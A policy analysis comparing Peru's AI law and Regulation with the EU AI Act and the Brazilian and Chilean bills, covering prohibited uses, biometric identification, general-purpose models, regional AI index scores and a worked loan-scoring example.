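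UNESCO and CAF have offered financial help for the process, but the Declaration of Montevideo does not specify an amount. The new roadmap has a 12-month horizon, but the governments' own working group is supposed to monitor it, and there is no known penalty for missing a deadline. The year without a summit suggests that deadlines can be missed without consequence.

Burbano proposed a good test of the declarations: "how many countries manage to translate these commitments into concrete public policies". By that test, Peru's results are weak so far. It has plenty of AI policy, but there is no good evidence that any rule or programme came from a declaration. Law 31814 predates all four declarations. The government drafted the Regulation while the first three summits were taking place, and the principles in its Article 7 resemble the Santiago list, but the ministers had taken that list from UNESCO.

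A small difference in wording suggests that Peru's drafters used UNESCO's text directly. Article 7 and UNESCO both list the same five kinds of effect under sustainability, but the Santiago declaration leaves out human effects. The ENIA can be explained without a regional summit, since the Regulation required a strategy and the OECD's Digital Policy Committee had asked for one.

A Peruvian readiness report, if one exists, would be the most likely sign that the declarations influenced Peru, since the ministers in Montevideo had encouraged every country to do the assessment. But UNESCO was also promoting the assessments independently of the summits, so Peru might have done one anyway. The declarations may also have helped Peruvian officials in ways that wouldn't appear in a legal text, such as by putting them in contact with colleagues who have faced the same problems.

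### Peru in the Latin American AI Index

The Latin American AI Index (ILIA, from its Spanish initials) allows a rough comparison of Peru with its neighbours. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and the UN's regional economic commission, ECLAC, publish it together. The index has three dimensions: enabling factors, such as infrastructure and talent; research, development and adoption; and governance (ECLAC, *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025*, 2025).

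The newest edition of the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) came out on 20 October 2026 and uses 126 indicators to give each of 20 countries a score out of 100. Peru came seventh with 52.7 points, just behind Argentina and just ahead of Mexico, according to Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026* (2026). That puts it in the middle group of "adopters", while Chile, Brazil and Uruguay are the region's three "pioneers".

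The overall score is a poor measure of the quality of a country's AI rules because it also reflects factors such as computing power and research. Argentina, for example, scored 55.6 overall but 70.3 for governance. Canal-AR gave that breakdown only for Argentina, so Peru's 2026 governance score is unclear. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's index, which Globethics cited, comes closer to comparing governance alone, and Peru is level with Chile and Brazil in that index.

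| Country | ILIA 2026, overall score | AI and Democratic Values Index 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 71.4 | 8 |
| Brazil | 68.4 | 8 |
| Uruguay | 67.0 | 10 |
| Peru | 52.7 | 8 |

At the launch, ECLAC's executive secretary, José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, said that access to AI tools is not enough without data, skilled people, management capacity and supportive policies (Belaich, *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran la región en inteligencia artificial*, 2026). About 85 per cent of the countries have a national AI strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have a budget for theirs (TeleSemana, *ILIA 2026*, 2026). Peru's ENIA is therefore one of many strategies in the region without dedicated funds.

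ILIA's country profile *Perú* (2024) gives Peru a governance score of 54.83, compared with a regional average of 37.46, and ranks it seventh. Peru had scored 65.08 in 2023, but the index's makers attributed the fall to new indicators, so scores from different editions are hard to compare. Peru's score for international engagement, one part of the governance score, rose from 25 to 75, largely because the index had begun to count the international agreements a country had signed.

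Peru also received the full 100 points for AI regulation in 2024, presumably for Law 31814, although the Regulation did not yet exist and nobody had the power to fine a company for breaking the law. It received zero for institutions because it had no body dedicated to AI. The SGTD was already the national authority, but it also ran the rest of the government's digital policy.

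## How do Peru's rules compare with the EU AI Act and the Brazilian and Chilean bills?

Peru and the European Union have AI rules in force, while Brazil and Chile were still debating theirs in early December 2026. Peru took much of its list of dangerous uses, and some of the phrasing, from the EU's. The two regimes differ most in their penalties for breaches. The EU can fine a company tens of millions of euros, but Peru cannot fine anyone under its AI rules.

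### What is law and what is a proposal

The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it directly binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states. It became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them days before the deadline. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, schooling and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

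One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one of these standards. The Omnibus kept the existing bans and the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Omnibus also banned AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026.

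Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies, which does not appear to have voted on it yet. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate, which would have to vote again on any changes (Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Congress then postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The comparison below uses the Senate's text, which the deputies may change.

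Chile has two competing versions of one bill, Boletín 16821-19. The previous government, under Gabriel Boric, wrote the original on the EU model, and the lower house has passed it. A Senate committee unanimously approved it in principle in November 2026, after waiting for a replacement text that the new government had not yet filed (CNN Chile, *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*). President José Antonio Kast's government filed that text on 4 December. It would let AI be developed and used without prior authorisation and leave penalties to sectoral and general laws (Olmos and Rivera, 2026, *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*).

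| | EU | Brazil (Senate text) | Chile (original bill) | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Law; high-risk duties from December 2027 | Proposal | Proposal; the government wants to replace it | Law; duties phased in until 2029 |
| Prohibited uses | Include manipulation, social scoring, crime prediction from profiling alone, and inferring emotions at work or school | Include manipulation, social scoring by the state, crime prediction from profiles, and autonomous weapons | Include social scoring, harmful manipulation and most live biometric recognition in public | Six kinds, including manipulation, some mass surveillance and crime prediction from profiles |
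| High-risk duties | Risk management, data quality, records, human oversight | Testing, control of bias, records, human oversight | Stricter duties in education, employment, health and public order | Notice to users, records, human oversight in key sectors |
| Impact assessments | Compulsory for public bodies and some companies, including lenders | Compulsory for high-risk systems | No known requirement | Compulsory for public bodies, voluntary for companies |
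| General-purpose models | Separate duties, heavier for the most powerful | Separate duties | No known separate duties | No separate duties |
| Regulator | National authorities; European Commission for general-purpose models | Data protection authority, with sector regulators | A supervisory body that can audit and fine | SGTD, which cannot fine |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | R$50 million per breach (about US$9 million) | 20,000 monthly tax units (about US$1.4 million) | None under the AI rules |

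### Did Peru copy the EU?

Parts of Peru's Regulation borrow their wording from the EU AI Act. The best evidence is a change in vocabulary. The definitions use *persona natural*, the Peruvian legal term for a human being, but the passages on predicting crime and inferring emotions use *persona física*, the term in the Spanish version of the AI Act. The exception for systems that infer emotions and are installed or marketed "for medical or safety reasons" also matches the EU's almost word for word, as does the exemption for fraud detection in the item on credit scoring.

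Peru's rules borrow wording from the EU AI Act but do not always give it the same effect. The EU bans the use of AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, while Article 24 of Peru's rules lists it as a high-risk use. A call centre in Lima may therefore use software to infer its agents' moods from their voices if it tells the people concerned and keeps a record of how the system works. Those duties probably start only in September 2027, the date set for uses in commerce and labour.

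Peru's rule on predicting crime is stricter than the EU's. The EU bans predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, so software that combines a profile with other evidence can be legal. Article 23 of Peru's Regulation omits the word "solely" and, read literally, bans any prediction that uses a profile to estimate whether someone will offend, even if the software also uses other data. Both texts allow systems that help a person assess whether someone took part in a crime that has already happened.

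Peru's Regulation omits most of what makes the AI Act enforceable. Under the Act, which works like product-safety law, a company that sells a high-risk system must check that it conforms to the rules before sale, register it in many cases, monitor it afterwards and report serious incidents. Peru has no equivalent system. It also added rules of its own, such as a ban on civilian systems that can kill autonomously and a duty to publish the source code of publicly funded AI, and it took its definition of AI from the OECD's text or a closely related one. Calling the Regulation a copy of the AI Act therefore overstates how much it borrows from Europe and how strong it is.

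### Live biometric identification

The EU bans the police from using real-time biometric identification in public spaces except for three purposes: to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to locate suspects in 16 kinds of crime that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The member state must also have passed a law allowing such use, and a judge or independent authority must authorise each use. In an emergency the police can start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours.

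Peru's exception covers the "preliminary investigation" of a much longer list of crimes and has no such step. The two lists partly overlap. Aggravated robbery resembles the EU's "organised or armed robbery", and a prosecutor could perhaps treat illegal mining as an environmental crime, which the EU also lists. The EU does not list extortion, money laundering or offences against the public administration. Several items in Peru's list also begin with "such as", so the police could argue that the exception covers similar crimes that it does not name.

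The basic ban is broader in one respect, because it also covers shops, stadiums and other private users. But it prohibits real-time identification "for the categorisation" of people, which mixes two practices the EU treats separately. Identification means finding out who someone is, while categorisation means sorting people into groups, for instance by apparent ethnicity. The police could argue that the ban doesn't cover searching a crowd for one wanted man, because that doesn't involve categorising anyone. The SGTD could settle the question with a binding opinion.

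### General-purpose models

Under the AI Act, the maker of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

Peru's rules assign risk levels to uses of AI, so a general-purpose model has no risk level until someone applies it. If a clinic in Arequipa builds a diagnostic assistant on a foreign company's model, the clinic has to keep a record of the data sources and the logic of the algorithm. It may know neither, and Peruvian law gives it no right to demand this information from the model's maker. Peru could most easily benefit from foreign rules here, since a maker that has already prepared documents for European customers could share them with Peruvian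 ones.

### What Brazil and Chile would do differently

Brazil's bill would give the main role to the data protection authority, ANPD, which would coordinate the regulators of banking, health and other sectors. ANPD can already fine companies under data protection law. Chile's original bill would also let its supervisory body audit high-risk systems and fine companies. Peru's SGTD, by contrast, can only refer breaches to other authorities.

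The Chilean government's replacement would bring Chile much closer to Peru. It focuses on the state and leaves sanctions to other laws, so a company would be penalized only where one of those laws provided for it. Peru has kept its risk categories, but Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, had planned to drop Chile's, according to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026).

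Of the Latin American texts, the Brazilian Senate's would give the most rights to people affected by high-risk systems. These people could demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask for human review, while Peru's rules give them only the right to an explanation. A separate Brazilian bill on AI and consumers, which a committee approved in June 2026, would add discrimination audits and human review of automated decisions (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)).

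Copyright divides the three countries more sharply. Brazil's main bill would make AI developers pay rights holders (Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026)). Peru's Article 7 requires developers to respect copyright under existing law but does not settle whether they need a licence to train a model on someone's work. Chile has been debating that question in a separate economic reform. In July, its finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, promised a third version of the disputed article, while senators doubted that it belonged in the reform (El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026)). The Chilean government's new AI text leaves the use of protected works for later debate.

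Peru's incentives are mostly services rather than money. Developers can apply to a controlled testing environment, researchers may get access to public cloud computing, and small firms are to receive help finding finance. Brazil's bill also provides for testing environments, and each EU country should have one by August 2027. In Chile, a draft by Lincolao went further and let technology firms immediately deduct the full cost of their investments from taxable profits. The finance ministry and the president's advisers were among those who objected, partly because of the cost to the treasury, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026). Tax incentives are now also left to the debate in Congress.

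### A bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a private bank trains a model on past customers' repayments and uses it to accept or reject people who apply for loans.

**In Peru**, this is a high-risk use under Article 24, except for any part of the system that only detects fraud. Since 10 September 2026 the bank has had to tell applicants what the system does, keep a record of the system's data and logic, and have trained staff who can overrule it. It does not have to do an impact assessment. It is unclear whether the bank must explain a rejection, because Article 25 requires an explanation only when a decision affects human rights, and the bank could argue that nobody has a human right to a loan. An applicant who suspects discrimination has a stronger claim to an explanation, but may need that explanation to find out whether there was any discrimination.

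Peru's Data Protection Law gives people some protection against decisions based only on automated profiling. It exempts decisions made while negotiating a contract, which would normally include a loan, but the applicant may still present their case. A bank that misuses personal data risks a fine of up to 100 tax units, or roughly US$160,000.

**In the EU**, the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to the bank from December 2027. It will have to manage the model's risks, control the quality of its data and carry out an impact assessment, which the Act requires of private lenders as well as public bodies. The assessment must identify who could be harmed and what the bank will do if that happens, and the bank must report the results to the authority. A rejected applicant will be able to demand an explanation of the model's role in the decision. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or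 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A model in service before the deadline is exempt until the bank significantly changes its design, which gives some banks a reason to launch early.

European applicants have some protection in the meantime under data protection law. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under that law if lenders rely on it heavily.

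**In Brazil**, the bank has no AI-specific duties yet. Data protection law already lets applicants ask for a review of automated decisions about their credit profile, though a human doesn't have to conduct the review. The 2023 draft of the AI bill listed credit scoring as high-risk. The deputies will decide whether the final version also lists it, and therefore whether the bank would need an impact assessment.

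**In Chile**, credit is not among the sectors the Senate highlighted in the original bill, and under the government's version the bank would answer to financial and consumer law. A new data protection law with rules on automated decisions was due to take effect in December 2026, but in October a bill to postpone it by a year was advancing, according to the Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). It is unclear whether the postponement became law in time.

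Peru is therefore the only one of the four jurisdictions where AI-specific duties for high-risk systems already apply to this bank, though ignoring those duties would also cost it the least.

### The dispute over lighter rules

The Peruvian legislator David Jiménez Heredia proposed his bill because he finds the country's rules too weak, and the loan example supports his view. A rejected applicant has no register to consult, no guaranteed assessment to request and no AI regulator that can punish the bank.

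The clearest recent arguments for lighter rules come from abroad. In T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026), Lincolao called Chile's EU-style bill "incongruous" and preferred the approaches of the United States and Singapore, which she associates with investment and innovation. She warned that a country that only observes the technology is a passenger. From within Europe, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus only delayed the problem. Both arguments also apply to Peru, which has fewer specialists and a much smaller market than the EU, although neither was made about Peru.

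The European Commission estimates that compliance costs an extra €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). That would be between a tenth and a fifth of yearly sales for the largest businesses that Peru's timetable treats as microenterprises, which sell about US$240,000 a year. Compliance would cost less in Peru because wages are lower, but the cost could still deter a small software firm from entering the market. The EU's trouble with its standards is also a warning for Peru, which would have had to build a similar system with no new money.

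Peru exempts both banks and start-ups from the compulsory assessment, although the same sums mean little to a bank. The Regulation already sets deadlines by company size and sector, so it could also have required assessments from large lenders, insurers and hospitals while leaving them voluntary for microenterprises. The decree's preamble mentions a favourable review of its regulatory impact analysis, which may explain why the government chose a blanket exemption.

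The cost argument also doesn't justify the lack of sanctions. Keeping a record of a model costs a bank the same whether or not an authority can fine it for failing to do so. Experts in Chile raised a similar concern about their government's plans, warning that it must cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected (Corvalán, 2026, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*). Peru could keep its short list of duties and still give an authority the power to enforce them.
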